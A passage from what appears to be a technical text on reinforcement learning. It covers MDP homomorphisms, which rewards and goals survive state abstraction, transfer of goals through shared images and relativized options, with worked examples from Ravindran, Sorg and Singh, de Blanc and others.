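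Whether two rewards are equivalent can also depend on the environment. A bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails has the same expected reward as no bet at all. With a biased coin, the two are no longer equivalent. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend on the next state, rewards with the same expected values can come to have any expected values wherever the transition probabilities change. An image that stores only the bet's expected reward under a fair coin therefore does not determine its expected reward under a biased one.

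### No goal at all, and several at once

If every state-action pair earns the same reward k, the whole process collapses to a single state with a single action that earns k and returns to the same state. Both conditions hold because the rewards match and every pair leads to the only block with probability 1. The value is k / (1 − γ) everywhere, so with γ = 0.9 and k = 1 it is 10. This model is correct, since every policy is optimal for a constant reward, but it can represent only constant rewards. A program that learns its own map can collapse the process in the same way before it has found any reward.

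A penalty of 1 per step until the agent reaches a goal is not constant across states, because it stops at the goal. A homomorphism therefore cannot merge the goal with the other states.

A person with several goals may want one model that serves them all. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues use a vector reward with one component for each objective. An image preserves such a reward only if every component is constant on every block. Two state-action pairs whose rewards differ on any objective must therefore be in different blocks, so the partition must be at least as fine as the coarsest partition that refines those for all the separate goals (their common refinement).

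Preserving two rewards at once can undo most of the reduction. Suppose one person earns 1 for every step taken from the top row of a five-by-five board, and another earns 1 for every step taken from the right-hand column. The first reward depends only on the row and the second only on the column, so each has an image of five states. Preserving both requires both coordinates, and therefore all 25 cells. If the two people agree to maximize the sum of their rewards, the board regains its diagonal symmetry and folds to 15 states. This smaller model works only while both rewards have equal weight, so changing the weights later requires the full 25 states.

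When transitions are deterministic and the map leaves actions unchanged, the common refinement of the state partitions is itself a valid partition. When transitions are random, the common refinement may be too coarse. Suppose the agent tosses two coins in either of two states, u and v. From u the coins always match, and two heads is as likely as two tails. From v they always differ, and each coin is equally likely to be the one that lands heads. The agent sees the coins and then chooses between "take", which pays Ann 1 if the first coin is heads and Ben 1 if the second is heads, and "pass", which pays each of them 0.5.

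For Ann alone, u and v are equivalent, because only the first coin matters and it lands heads half the time in both. The same is true for Ben and the second coin. So u and v share a block in both partitions and in their common refinement. But the refinement distinguishes all four outcomes of the toss, and u leads to two heads with probability 0.5 while v never does, so the algorithm has to split u from v. The split matters for the total reward. From u the agent takes 2 after two heads and passes for 1 after two tails, an average of 1.5 before discounting. From v it can never get more than 1.

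### From preserved rewards to preserved goals

Lee and colleagues describe an MDP homomorphism as collapsing distinctions that are redundant for control. It is tempting to conclude that such a map preserves whatever the agent's designer wants. Written out in full, the argument is as follows:

- The map preserves expected rewards and block transition probabilities.
- An optimal policy for the image of such a map lifts to a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of that reward in the original process.
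- The reward used to build the map states the whole goal.
- The goal is to maximize the expected discounted sum of that reward.
- Therefore the image's best policy lifts to the best policy for the goal.

The argument is valid. Its premise about what the map preserves is true by definition, and Ravindran proved its premise about lifting. The other two premises are about what somebody wants, and no property of the map can establish them.

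#### Does the reward state the whole goal?

In the +c/−c example, the designer built the map from the original reward and left out the preference for s₂. This could happen through oversight or because the preference arose later. It could also happen when a program infers the reward from data, because several rewards may fit the data equally well.

Suppose a program infers a reward from an expert who always takes a₁ in s₁ and s₂ and a₂ in s₃. This behaviour is optimal with c = 0.3, but it is also optimal with c = 0, when the choice in s₁ does not matter. If the program chooses the simpler reward, c = 0, the refinement algorithm merges the two actions in s₁. The lifted policy with an even split is then worth 0.859 under the expert's reward, compared with 1.053 for the expert's own policy. More recordings of the same expert wouldn't distinguish the two rewards.

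Skalse and colleagues show two ways to learn more about the reward. If the program knows that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time, it can rule out c = 0 because she never takes a₂ in s₁. The program could also ask her to compare short sequences of states and actions. In their idealized model, she makes mistakes more often when the two sequences have similar returns, and unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition. This result depends heavily on how her mistakes are modeled, because if she never made any, the program would learn only the order of the sequences and not how much better one is than another.

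#### Is the goal an expected discounted sum?

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues define the goal as maximizing expected return, as is standard, and the proof that optimal policies lift relies on this definition. A homomorphism preserves only the mean of each reward. If taking a₁ in s₁ always gives a reward of 0, while taking a₂ there gives 5 or −5 with equal probability, both actions have a mean reward of 0, so the map can merge them. The difference between them would still matter to someone who must avoid losing 5.

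Even when merged pairs have identical risks, the image may misstate them. In the four-state process, the 0.8 for the better action in s₂ is an average. The agent receives 1 if it reaches s₄ and nothing if it falls back to s₁, in which case it tries again two steps later. Its return from s₂ is therefore 1 with probability 0.8 and less than 1 otherwise. If we read the image literally, the better action in σ₂ gives a reward of exactly 0.8 every time, so the return is 0.8 with probability 0.8 and at least 1.448 otherwise. Both versions have a mean return of 0.955, but the probability of a return of at least 1 is 0.2 in the image and 0.8 in the original process.

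We can require the map to merge only state-action pairs that have the same joint distribution of reward and next block, and require the image to store that distribution. The return of a lifted policy then has the same distribution as the return of the image policy. Some risk-sensitive goals also need a larger state. For example, to maximize the chance of earning at least 1 in total, the agent may need to know how much it has already earned.

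*A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) addresses the same problem by enlarging the state. Some formulas for the variance of the return work only if each reward is a fixed function of the state. The paper's transformation creates an augmented state for each situation that determines an immediate reward, which preserves the whole sequence of rewards instead of only their means. In the four-state process, a step from s₂ to s₄ and a step from s₂ back to s₁ would have different augmented states. The paper presents the transformation as a version of an MDP homomorphism, although it is meant to keep information rather than shrink the process.

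People also impose limits that they do not want to trade against reward. Suppose the agent may make at most 0.3 discounted visits to s₃. In the table of visits above, always taking a₁ in s₁ gives 0.215 visits, which satisfies the limit, while the even split gives 0.537, which breaks it. All policies in that table have the same value and the same 1.074 visits to σ₂ in the image, so the permitted ones cannot be identified from the image.

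The remedy is to treat the limited quantity as another reward and require it to be constant on blocks as well. For any policy of the original process, the block totals of its occupancy are the occupancy of some policy of the image. The lift of that policy has the same block totals as the first policy, so it earns the same reward and uses the same amount of the limited quantity. The best permitted policy of the image therefore lifts to a best permitted policy of the original.

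### Detecting a merge

Given the map and a candidate reward, one can check for merges by computing the difference between the largest and smallest reward among the pairs in each block. The reward survives if this difference is zero in every block. Otherwise, solving the linear equations for the potential shows whether shaping can remove the differences. In a process too large to list, one can sample pairs that share an image and compare their rewards. A single mismatch shows that the reward is not constant on blocks, but a sample without mismatches proves nothing about the pairs outside it.

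One can also test a goal that nobody has written down as a table of rewards, if someone can score the results. The test is to lift the same image policy in several ways, run each version in the original process from the same starting state, and compare the average scores. If the reward survives, every split has the same value. Shaping doesn't change this, because it shifts the value of every policy from that state by the same amount. A real difference between splits, such as the 1.053 and 0.666 in the example with c = 0.3, therefore means the map has merged something the scorer cares about. Equal scores are weaker evidence, since the best policy may not be a lift.

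Neither method works with the image alone. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object inherits its ambiguity. In the four-state example, the averaged image is the same for c = 0, c = 0.3 and c = −0.3, so its optimal policy, its values and any data simulated from it are too, however much data there is.

Records of real runs do not help either if they contain only image states, abstract actions and rewards. Suppose the agent uses the even split with c = 0.3. When it takes α₂ in σ₂, the logged reward is 1.1 about half the time and 0.5 otherwise. Each visit to σ₂ follows a fresh random choice in s₁, and s₂ and s₃ lead to the other blocks with the same probabilities. The log therefore looks exactly like one from a three-state process with random rewards, where 0.859 is the best any policy can achieve from σ₁. Telling the two apart requires a record of which action the agent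 took in s₁. If it takes α₂ on the next step, its reward for that step averages 0.98 after a₁ and 0.62 after a₂.

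## Carrying a goal between two tasks that share an image

If two processes map onto the same image, a reward that the first map preserves can be pulled back through the second. This gives the agent in the second process a goal that nobody wrote for it. Transfer means using what an agent learned in one task to help it in another. Researchers call the first task the source and the second the target.

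### Down one map and up the other

Let h₁ map the state-action pairs of the source M₁ onto those of an image N, and let h₂ map the pairs of the target M₂ onto the same image. Carrying a reward ρ from M₁ to M₂ takes four steps:

1. Choose the maps. Both must satisfy the transition condition. They need not match rewards, because M₂ may not have any yet.
2. Pass ρ down to N. This requires ρ to be constant on every block of h₁, and it defines a reward ρ′ on N.
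3. Pull ρ′ back to M₂ by setting ρ₂(s, a) = ρ′(h₂(s, a)). This always works, and ρ₂ is automatically constant on the blocks of h₂.
4. Solve N for ρ′, using the discount factor of M₂, and lift the policy to M₂. The lifted policy is optimal for ρ₂.

We can also transfer a policy already found in M₁ through the image. If the policy is optimal for ρ, we can pick any state from each block and give the image the abstract action corresponding to the policy's action there. Any state will do, because an action that is optimal in one state of a block has an optimal image. For other policies, the result depends on which state we pick. In the four-state process, "always a₁" becomes α₂ if we read it off at s₂ and α₁ if we read it off at s₃. From σ₁, these image policies have values 0.859 and 0.511, respectively.

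If the rewards don't have to match, any two processes have a common image, because every process maps onto the process with one state and one action. That map preserves only constant rewards, however, and a common image is more useful the more distinctions it keeps. If the maps must also preserve rewards and leave the actions unchanged, a common image exists exactly when a bisimulation relates the two processes, by Ravindran's theorem described earlier.

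### A corridor that arrives backwards

Let N be a corridor of three cells with two actions, left and right. A step into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The source is this same corridor, so h₁ is the identity. The target is another three-cell corridor with a lamp that turns red or blue at random at every step. The target has six states, and the obvious h₂ keeps the cell and drops the colour.

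Suppose the goal in the source is to reach the left end, with a reward of 1 for every step taken from the left-hand cell. Under h₂, the goal in the target is the same. But a second map drops the colour and reflects the corridor, sending the target's left-hand cell to the right-hand cell of N and the action "left" to "right". Every transition still matches, but the goal in the target becomes "reach the right end".

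For each map, the table gives the value of the resulting policy from the middle cell, calculated using the intended reward and γ = 0.9.

| Reward for each step taken from a cell | Obvious map | Reflected map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the left end | 9 | 0 |
| 2 at the left end, 1 at the right end | 18 | 9 |
| 1 at either end | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in the middle | 5.26 | 5.26 |

In the first row, the agent with the reflected map also expects a value of 9. It walks to the right-hand end and stays there. Exploring the corridor would not correct its error, because both maps predict every transition perfectly. The agent can tell them apart only by using a reward or other outside information.

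The goal "reach either end" can be carried over safely. The transfer may reverse the policy from "always left" to "always right", but both are optimal for that goal.

If the lamp never changes colour, there are four valid maps instead of two. One of them leaves the red corridor as it is and reflects the blue one, which changes the goal "reach the left end" to "reach the left end when the lamp is red and the right end when it is blue". All four maps leave the goal "reach either end" unchanged.

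### Which rewards arrive intact

Let a dynamic symmetry of N be an automorphism that only has to preserve the transitions. If τ is a dynamic symmetry and h₂ is a valid map for the transitions, applying h₂ and then τ gives another valid map. The two maps deliver the same reward to the target exactly when

ρ′(τ(σ, α)) = ρ′(σ, α)

for every pair (σ, α) of N, because h₂ reaches all of them. A reward that some dynamic symmetry changes is therefore ambiguous.

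The converse holds if we already know the target's blocks, meaning which of its pairs belong together. Two valid maps with the same blocks can differ only in which pair of the image N each block maps to. Both preserve the transitions, so the rearrangement that turns one into the other is a dynamic symmetry of N. So when the blocks are known, transfer is unambiguous exactly when no dynamic symmetry of N changes the reward.

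These are also the rewards that folding N by its dynamic symmetries would preserve. The corridor folds into two states, "end" and "middle", and its six state-action pairs fall into three orbits, so three of the six dimensions of rewards can transfer without ambiguity. The condition is stricter than necessary for some goals, because if a reward and its reflection differ only by potential-based shaping, it doesn't matter which one transfers.

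If the blocks aren't known, a goal can be ambiguous in the target even when the image has no symmetry. For example, suppose the image is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, which the agent can either toss or keep as it is. Exchanging heads and tails would change the probabilities, so the only dynamic symmetry is the identity. The target has two such coins, which the agent must toss together or keep together. We can map the target onto the image by looking only at the first coin or only at the second, so "get heads" can become a goal about either coin. When the first shows heads and the second tails, the agent should keep the coins under the first map but toss them under the second.

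### Information that settles the correspondence

A single labelled example can be enough to choose between the possible maps. If someone labels a cell in the target as corresponding to the left end, that rules out the reflected map. Labelling the middle cell would not help, because the reflection leaves it in place. An empty five-by-five board has eight rotations and reflections, including the one that leaves every cell in place. Labelling a corner leaves two of them possible, while labelling a cell next to a corner leaves only one, because the other seven all move that cell.

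One observed reward can replace the label. If the agent takes a step from an end of the target corridor and learns whether it earned 1 or 0, it knows which way round the goal should be. Providing that reward requires someone who can score the target task, whereas providing a label only requires someone who knows how the two tasks correspond.

Labels can also be built into the definition of the map. Wolfe and Barto, in *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms*, replace the reward with an output function y, which reports some aspect of each state-action pair, such as an object's position. The map must preserve this output instead of a reward:

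y′(f(s), g_s(a)) = y(s, a)

Any reward of the form r(y(s, a)) is then preserved, so one image serves a whole family of goals. The condition above also removes the ambiguity, because whichever valid map we use, the target receives the reward r(y′(h₂(s, a))), which equals r(y(s, a)). The reflected map is invalid if y gives the exact cell. It is allowed if y gives only whether the agent is at an end, but then no reward in the family distinguishes the ends. The argument also applies to the two coins, as long as y specifies which coin it describes. It assumes that the output means the same thing in both tasks.

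Wolfe and Barto use this to decide when two objects are of the same type. They build one process per object, whose output describes that object, and run the refinement algorithm on several of these processes at once. Two objects have the same type for a given output if the same abstract models apply to both. A policy for moving one object then lifts to the other.

Wolfe and Barto tested the method in 2006 on worlds of three coloured blocks, with the position of one "focus" block as the output. When blue blocks were more slippery than the rest, the algorithm found two types of block and six abstract models, three for each type. In another world, blocks stuck to blocks of the same colour. All blocks then had the same type, and the algorithm found four models. Three of these had 30 states. The fourth, for the case where exactly one of the other two blocks matched the focus block, had 60, because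 those two blocks behaved differently and so were not interchangeable. Wolfe and Barto say that learning was faster in the reduced models but give no figures.

### Targets that have their own reward

In most transfer studies, the target task has its own reward, and the map serves only to speed up learning. A poor correspondence therefore slows learning but does not change the agent's goal.

In *Using Homomorphisms to Transfer Options across Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2006), Soni and Singh dropped the reward condition and matched tasks on their transitions alone. They gave the agent a correspondence between the variables of the two tasks, and this correspondence usually allowed several maps. In their ball game example, a player has one teammate in the source task and two in the target. Either of the two can be matched to the one in the source, so there are two maps. Each map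 turns the source policy into an option in the target, and the agent learns from the target's rewards which option, if any, to use in each state.

In one of Soni and Singh's experiments, the target task was to reverse a stack of seven blocks. The source tasks had three to six blocks, and the results were averaged over thirty runs. When the source task was also to reverse a stack, transfer helped in every case. When the source task was to lay the blocks out on the table, a useful step towards reversing them, the policy from six blocks helped most. The policies from three and four blocks made the agent do worse than one that learned from scratch. Soni and Singh suggest that these policies were a distraction because they could be applied in many more states, including ones where laying out blocks was no use.

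The second experiment used Keepaway, a simulated soccer game in which keepers try to hold the ball while takers try to win it. Keepers that had learned to play three against two then learned four against three. They reached an average hold of eight seconds about half an hour sooner than keepers without the earlier training, but after three hours the two groups performed equally well. Each group's learning curve came from a single run, so the half hour is a rough figure. The goal of holding the ball also doesn't depend on which teammate is which, so exchanging teammates could not have distorted it.

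Walsh, Li and Littman transfer even less in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Their algorithm, GATA, carries over only the decision about which features to ignore. It solves several source tasks and keeps every feature that mattered in at least one of them. The agent then solves the target task from scratch, using only those features.

They illustrate it with a small grid whose state also includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. Changing the colour costs more for some colours than for others, but the agent never needs to change it. The features that GATA keeps depend on what merged states must share:

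| What merged states must share | Features kept | Growth of the state space with d | Optimal policy in the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q∗ for every action | Colour, both coordinates | d | Yes |
| A best action and its value | Both coordinates | None | Yes |
| A best action | One coordinate | None | No |

With no abstraction, the number of states grows as d². An optimal policy is guaranteed only when there are many source tasks. Walsh and colleagues point out that with few sources, or with an unusual target, the features that GATA keeps may not be enough. In their example, all three versions drop the counter. If a target task rewarded the agent for setting the counter to zero, its goal states would be merged with other states, because the counter didn't matter in any of the source tasks.

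*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) gives a similar example. In a three-by-three grid, the agent earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. Always going right is optimal, so an abstraction built only to maximize reward can merge all nine cells into one state. In a second task, the reward is in another column and a barrier is in a different place. The agent now needs to know its column to decide whether to go left or right, but the single merged state doesn't distinguish between columns.

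Lehnert and colleagues recommend reward-predictive abstractions, in which the abstract state must be enough to predict the expected sequence of rewards that follows any sequence of actions. On the board, this keeps the three columns apart and merges only the rows, and the same three states serve for both tasks. The agent reuses this grouping and learns the new rewards and transitions within it. The three states still could not represent a goal that depended on the row. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) acknowledges that if the information a representation kept is not relevant to a later task, the agent has to return to the original states and learn a new representation.

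When no exact correspondence exists, the agent can copy actions from the most similar state. Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, a distance that is zero between bisimilar states and grows as their rewards and transitions diverge. The standard metric takes the largest difference over all actions, so two states can be far apart because of an action that is a poor choice in both. They show that such metrics are too pessimistic and propose variants that choose better actions to transfer. They also report that transfer worked better when it included temporally extended actions than with single-step actions alone.

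### Goals by analogy

Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that isn't given the exact goal for its present situation and has to infer it from an example of an analogous task. Their method, goal-conditioned bisimulation, compares state-goal pairs instead of single states and groups pairs that pose the same task. They tested it on simulated manipulation tasks with new goals.

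An agent in the middle cell of the corridor might have either the left end or the right end as its goal. An ordinary bisimulation distinguishes these two tasks because the action "left" succeeds in one and fails in the other. A homomorphism would treat them as the same task.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also prove that their representation is sufficient for any later task whose reward depends only on the state. This fits the fact that weighted sums of surviving rewards also survive, since in a finite process any reward that depends only on the state is a weighted sum of rewards for being in particular states. To support all these tasks, however, the model cannot merge any two states that could be separate goals.

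Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, adapt the method to learn skills in one maze that also work in mazes with other layouts. They compare actions instead of rewards. For two recorded steps, with states s and t, goals g and k, actions a and b, and next states s′ and t′, they train a network ψ so that

‖ψ(s, g) − ψ(t, k)‖ ≈ ‖a − b‖ + γ‖ψ(s′, g) − ψ(t′, k)‖

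Two state-goal pairs are close if the recorded data show similar actions leading from each state towards its goal. The recorded actions need not be optimal. A second network groups states with similar local dynamics, and each skill receives only this summary of the state, so it can't memorize the training maze. In one example from a simulated kitchen, a skill for moving a kettle should work whether or not the microwave door is open.

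Abbasfar and colleagues report that their skills transferred to new mazes better than those from existing methods that learn to reach goals from recorded data. Their method assumes deterministic transitions. Because it uses actions as the measure, walking left to one end of the corridor and walking right to the other are far apart under ψ. For the same reason, it cannot recognize that cells A and B on the mirrored board pose the same problem.

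### Mapping one state to several

Tasks from an agent's past rarely match a new one exactly. Sorg and Singh (2009), in *Transfer via Soft Homomorphisms*, therefore let a target state s map to several source states at once, with probabilities f_s(x) that sum to 1. Actions keep their names. The two conditions on a homomorphism become conditions on averages:

Σₓ R′(x, a) f_s(x) = R(s, a)

Σₓ T′(x, a, x′) f_s(x) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) f_s′(x′)

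Here R′ and T′ are the rewards and transition probabilities of the source, and R and T are those of the target. For example, suppose one action in a target state reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The source has one state where the first action always succeeds and the second always fails, and another where each action succeeds half the time. Weighting these source states by 0.6 and 0.4 respectively gives the target's probabilities, although no ordinary homomorphism exists.

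The agent transfers what it has learned by averaging the optimal values of the source states. Sorg and Singh prove that this average is never below the target's true Q∗. It can be higher, because it is computed as if the agent could choose the best action separately for each source state in the mixture. The error is zero if those source states all have the same best actions, and small if every target state maps almost entirely to one source state.

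The conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a standard solver finds a soft homomorphism in polynomial time whenever one exists. In one test, the source was a three-bit counter with 8 states, and the targets were counters of up to 16 bits, or 65,536 states, in which only the lowest three bits affected the reward. The solver found the exact map within minutes. In another test, an agent that had learned to walk to the centre of a grid had to catch a moving mouse in a continuous space. It learned an approximate map from random actions, and the best transferred policies were close to optimal. This took up to four million steps, and Sorg and Singh do not claim that the method is data-efficient.

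Because the conditions are linear, any weighted average of two maps that satisfy them also satisfies them, and averaging can erase a goal. Suppose an agent can toss a fair coin or leave it as it is, and the reward condition is left out. One valid map sends heads to heads and another sends heads to tails. Their equal mixture is also valid, but it turns a reward of 1 for heads into a reward of 0.5 for both heads and tails, so the goal is lost. Sorg and Singh's procedure avoids this by requiring the rewards of the two tasks to match, but the target task must then already have a reward. They note that the solution is unique if the columns of the matrix of conditions are linearly independent. Applying the same check to the transition conditions alone would show whether a goal can be transferred without ambiguity, as long as actions have the same names in both tasks.

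### A utility function in a new model of the world

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its whole model of the world, or ontology. A programmer has written a utility function U for the states of the old model. When the agent adopts a better model, those states may no longer exist. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms, and which then learns quantum physics.

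De Blanc proposes a map φ from the new states to probability distributions over the old ones. The utility of a new state is the average of U over the old states it maps to. This is the pullback from the corridor example, with the old model in place of the image. To choose φ, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's transitions and observations as well as possible. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

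He tested the idea on a corridor that the agent believes has four cells and then discovers has five. The agent wants to stand at the right-hand end. A search for φ from random starting points found several local optima. In the best of ten runs, φ mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second cell to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the new middle cell to the old second or third with nearly equal probability. The right-hand end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other cell had 0. Goals about interior cells transfer less precisely. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, the new second cell would have a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

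"Reach the right end" changes under reflection, so it should be ambiguous by the criterion above, but it carries over correctly because de Blanc holds the agent's sensors and actions fixed. The sensors show which end the agent is at, and the actions include a known step "right". Either fact alone rules out the reflection. The actions are enough because a step right leaves the agent in place at the right-hand end but not at the left-hand end. If the map could rename both the observations and the actions, the reversed corridor would fit equally well.

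A symmetry that the agent cannot detect through its sensors or actions remains a problem. Suppose the fair coin is under a cup, so that the agent can toss it or leave it but never sees it, and the goal is heads. Exchanging heads and tails changes no transition and no observation. A new model containing the same coin therefore has two perfect maps to the old one. The search may return either, so a goal of heads in the old model can become a goal of tails in the new one.

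De Blanc asks that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their state labels, and that it be an isomorphism (a one-to-one map that preserves everything) if the models are isomorphic. No rule can meet both requirements for the hidden coin. Exchanging the labels in the new model leaves its structure unchanged, so φ would have to treat heads and tails alike, but an isomorphism must map them to different states.

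The ambiguity affects only goals about differences that the agent could not detect with any experiment available to it. An agent whose goals concern only its own observations would never face it, and de Blanc mentions such agents as one way to avoid the whole problem. He finds them unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, not the signals it receives.

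## Partial maps and relativized options

Two tasks can share a useful image only if each has one, and most large tasks don't. Ravindran gives the example of a grid with several rooms and a central hall. With the goal in one position, the whole grid maps onto a smaller one, but when the goal moves to any of several other squares, he finds no non-trivial image. Each room still maps onto a common model of a room, because an agent leaving a room faces the same walls and doorway wherever the goal is.

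### Mapping only part of a process

In Ravindran's partial homomorphisms, the designer selects the state-action pairs that the image has to model correctly, such as those inside the rooms. The image has an extra absorbing state τ with a single action α, which always returns to τ. Every state outside the selected part maps to τ, and every action there maps to α. The two homomorphism conditions have to hold only in states that do not map to τ.

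The map merges all the states outside the rooms into one block. The probability of leaving a room therefore has to match that in the reduced model, but where the agent ends up does not. The map can preserve a reward for leaving by a particular door, because the last step before leaving still starts inside the room. It can't preserve a goal that depends on what happens afterwards, because the reduced model doesn't distinguish between the states outside.

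A partial map can also leave out actions. In Ravindran's example, a hammer and a shoe behave alike when someone uses them to hit a nail, although they have little else in common. A map that covers only the hitting action can merge them.

Lifting a policy from such an image gives only a partial policy for the original process, because the image doesn't specify actions for states that map to τ. The agent also needs a way to decide when to start and stop following this partial policy.

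### Options and the time they take

An option provides this because it has a policy, a set of states in which the agent may start it, and a function β that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In Ravindran's formulation, the designer describes the subtask as a small decision process with its own reward, called the option MDP, and the option's policy is a solution to that MDP. The agent can then learn its options while it learns the main task.

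Options take different lengths of time, so an agent that chooses among them faces a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP). Its transition function P(s, a, t, N) gives the probability that a, started in s, ends in t after N steps. An SMDP homomorphism has to satisfy the two conditions for every duration N separately:

P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(t), N) = Σ P(s, a, t′, N), summed over all t′ in [t]

R′(f(s), g_s(a), N) = R(s, a, N)

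These conditions are harder to meet. Suppose an option takes 12 steps to leave one room and 14 to leave another. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that follows immediately is worth 0.28 in the first case and 0.23 in the second, so a homomorphism cannot merge the two cases. Unlike the conditions for MDPs, these also depend on the discount factor, because R(s, a, N) includes the discounting of rewards within the option. Ravindran often ignores durations. This is justified in tasks that always end and do not discount rewards, and he also accepts it where a quick solution matters more than the best one.

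### One policy for five rooms

A relativized option combines an option with a partial homomorphism. Its policy is defined on the image MDP, and how the agent lifts that policy to the original MDP depends on the state in which the option starts.

Ravindran's main example has five rooms off a corridor, each a 10 × 10 grid with some obstacles and one object. The agent receives a reward of 1 only when it has collected all five objects and returned to the corridor. Each action has a 0.1 probability of moving it in the wrong direction. The state records the agent's room, its coordinates and which objects it has. Ignoring obstacles, the rooms alone account for 500 × 2⁵ = 16,000 states. Ravindran and Barto say that the task as a whole has no non-trivial image.

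The rooms are rotations and reflections of one another, however, so a single option MDP can represent the subtask of fetching the object and leaving. It has at most 100 cells, each with or without the object, plus the absorbing state, and it gives a reward of 1 for leaving with the object. When the agent starts this option in room 3, each step works as follows:

1. Project the state. The map drops the room number and the objects of the other rooms. The coordinates run from 0 to 9 and east in the image corresponds to west in room 3, so a cell with x = 8 becomes a cell with x = 1.
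2. Choose an action in the image. Suppose that the policy there chooses east.
3. Lift the action. In room 3, east becomes west. In room 5 it would become north, and in rooms 1 and 2 it would still be east.
4. Take the action and observe the new state. If the agent is still in the room, it starts again from the first step. If it has left, its state maps to τ, the option stops, and the agent makes its next choice in the main task.

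For his 2004 thesis, Ravindran compared an agent that used this one relativized option with an agent that used five ordinary options, one for each room. Both learned the option policies and the main task at the same time, and he averaged the results over 100 runs. The agent with the relativized option improved on its initial performance by 60 per cent after 40 trials, while the other agent needed 110. In the long run, the two did not differ significantly. A third agent, which had no options, took about 30,000 trials to learn a reasonable policy.

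The relativized option is trained in all five rooms, while each ordinary option is trained in only one. The gain was less than fivefold, perhaps because both agents also had to learn the same main task.

Sharing a policy did not reduce the agent's final performance because the task is the same in every room. Suppose the owner now wants the agent to avoid a wet square in room 3. The corresponding squares of the five rooms have the same image, so a penalty for this square alone is not constant on blocks. An agent with five separate options could learn a detour for room 3, but the relativized option has to avoid the corresponding square in every room or in none.

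### Rooms that do not quite match

Ravindran also tested rooms that were only approximately alike. In the first test, the rooms had the same layout but slip probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.5 and 0. The option MDP used an average weighted by how often the agent visited each room, which approached the simple average of 0.25 as learning converged. The agent with the relativized option again learned faster at first, and its final performance was not significantly different. Although the average was wrong for four of the five rooms, the same policy was optimal in all of them.

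In the second test, the obstacles had different shapes in different rooms. The relativized option still gave faster learning at first, but its final performance was slightly worse, a statistically significant difference. Ravindran saw similar losses in other inexact cases, and in some of them the agent still failed to complete the task on certain trials after considerable training. Error bounds can give an upper limit on such losses in advance, though the limit is not always tight.

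In *Automated Spatio-Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, written under Ravindran's supervision, Mathew (2007) argues that requiring similarity in both transitions and rewards limits the real tasks these methods suit. His method finds skills from the transitions alone. It identifies regions, such as rooms, that an agent moving at random rarely leaves, and treats crossing from one region to another as a skill. In one example, the two tasks are to reach the upper-left and upper-right corners of a two-room house. Both can use the skill of moving to the upper room, but a model with one state per room has the same state for both corners, so the agent has to finish each task with ordinary steps.

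### Choosing the transformation

In the experiments so far, the agent knew how each room corresponded to the image. In *Relativized Options*, Ravindran and Barto consider an agent that has the option MDP and a list of candidate transformations but does not know which one applies where. For instance, a robot that has learned to grasp objects with one arm might have a set of reflections and rotations to try with the other.

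The agent keeps a probability p(h) for each candidate h, separately for each room. Suppose that it takes action a in state s and arrives in t. If f and g_s are the maps that belong to h, the update is

pₙ(h) = P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(t)) × pₙ₋₁(h) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all candidates, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. A candidate gains if the image, seen through that candidate, made the observed move likely. At every step the agent acts on the candidate that is currently most probable.

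A square room has eight candidates, each with a starting probability of 0.125. Steps across open floor do not change these probabilities, because every rotation or reflection maps such a step to an equally likely one. The evidence comes from obstacles, the doorway and the object. Suppose the agent tries to go east but stays where it is, and slips divide evenly among the other three directions. One candidate has an obstacle in the matching direction, so it gives this event a probability of 0.9. A second has an obstacle on a different side, so it gives a probability of 0.1 / 3, or about 0.033. If the other six have no obstacle next to the cell, they give a probability of 0. After this update, the first candidate has a probability of about 0.96, the second about 0.04 and the other six 0.

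In the five-room task, the correct candidate transformation for room 5 was a 90-degree rotation, and its probability reached 1 by the tenth update in a typical run. Over 100 runs, the agent did not perform significantly worse than one that knew the transformations from the start, even with a slip of 0.7. Ravindran and Barto point out that nothing catastrophic could happen in these rooms, so the agent could recover from wrong choices.

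#### What the update can detect about a wrong goal

The update uses transition probabilities but not rewards. It still corrects most mistakes about the goal in the five-room task, because picking up the object changes the state. A candidate that places the object in the wrong corner therefore predicts a pickup that does not happen.

Exploration may not identify the correct candidate when the goal has no effect on the transitions, as in the reflected corridor of the previous section. For example, if the subtask is to stand in the far left corner of an empty room with a door in the middle of one wall, the correct candidate and its left-to-right reflection remain equally probable however long the agent explores.

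Adding rewards to the update would help only if the agent observed a reward for the subtask. In the five-room task, the agent observes no such reward, because the environment gives a reward only when the whole task is complete. The designer defined the reward for leaving a room with its object only in the option MDP.

Dividing by Z also hides a bad fit, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and some candidate ranks highest even if none is right. Z itself is the probability of the agent's latest observation under its current beliefs, so a run of low values would suggest that the room doesn't match the image under any candidate. But a room with the right layout and the wrong goal would still give high values.

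#### A game with no right answer in one room

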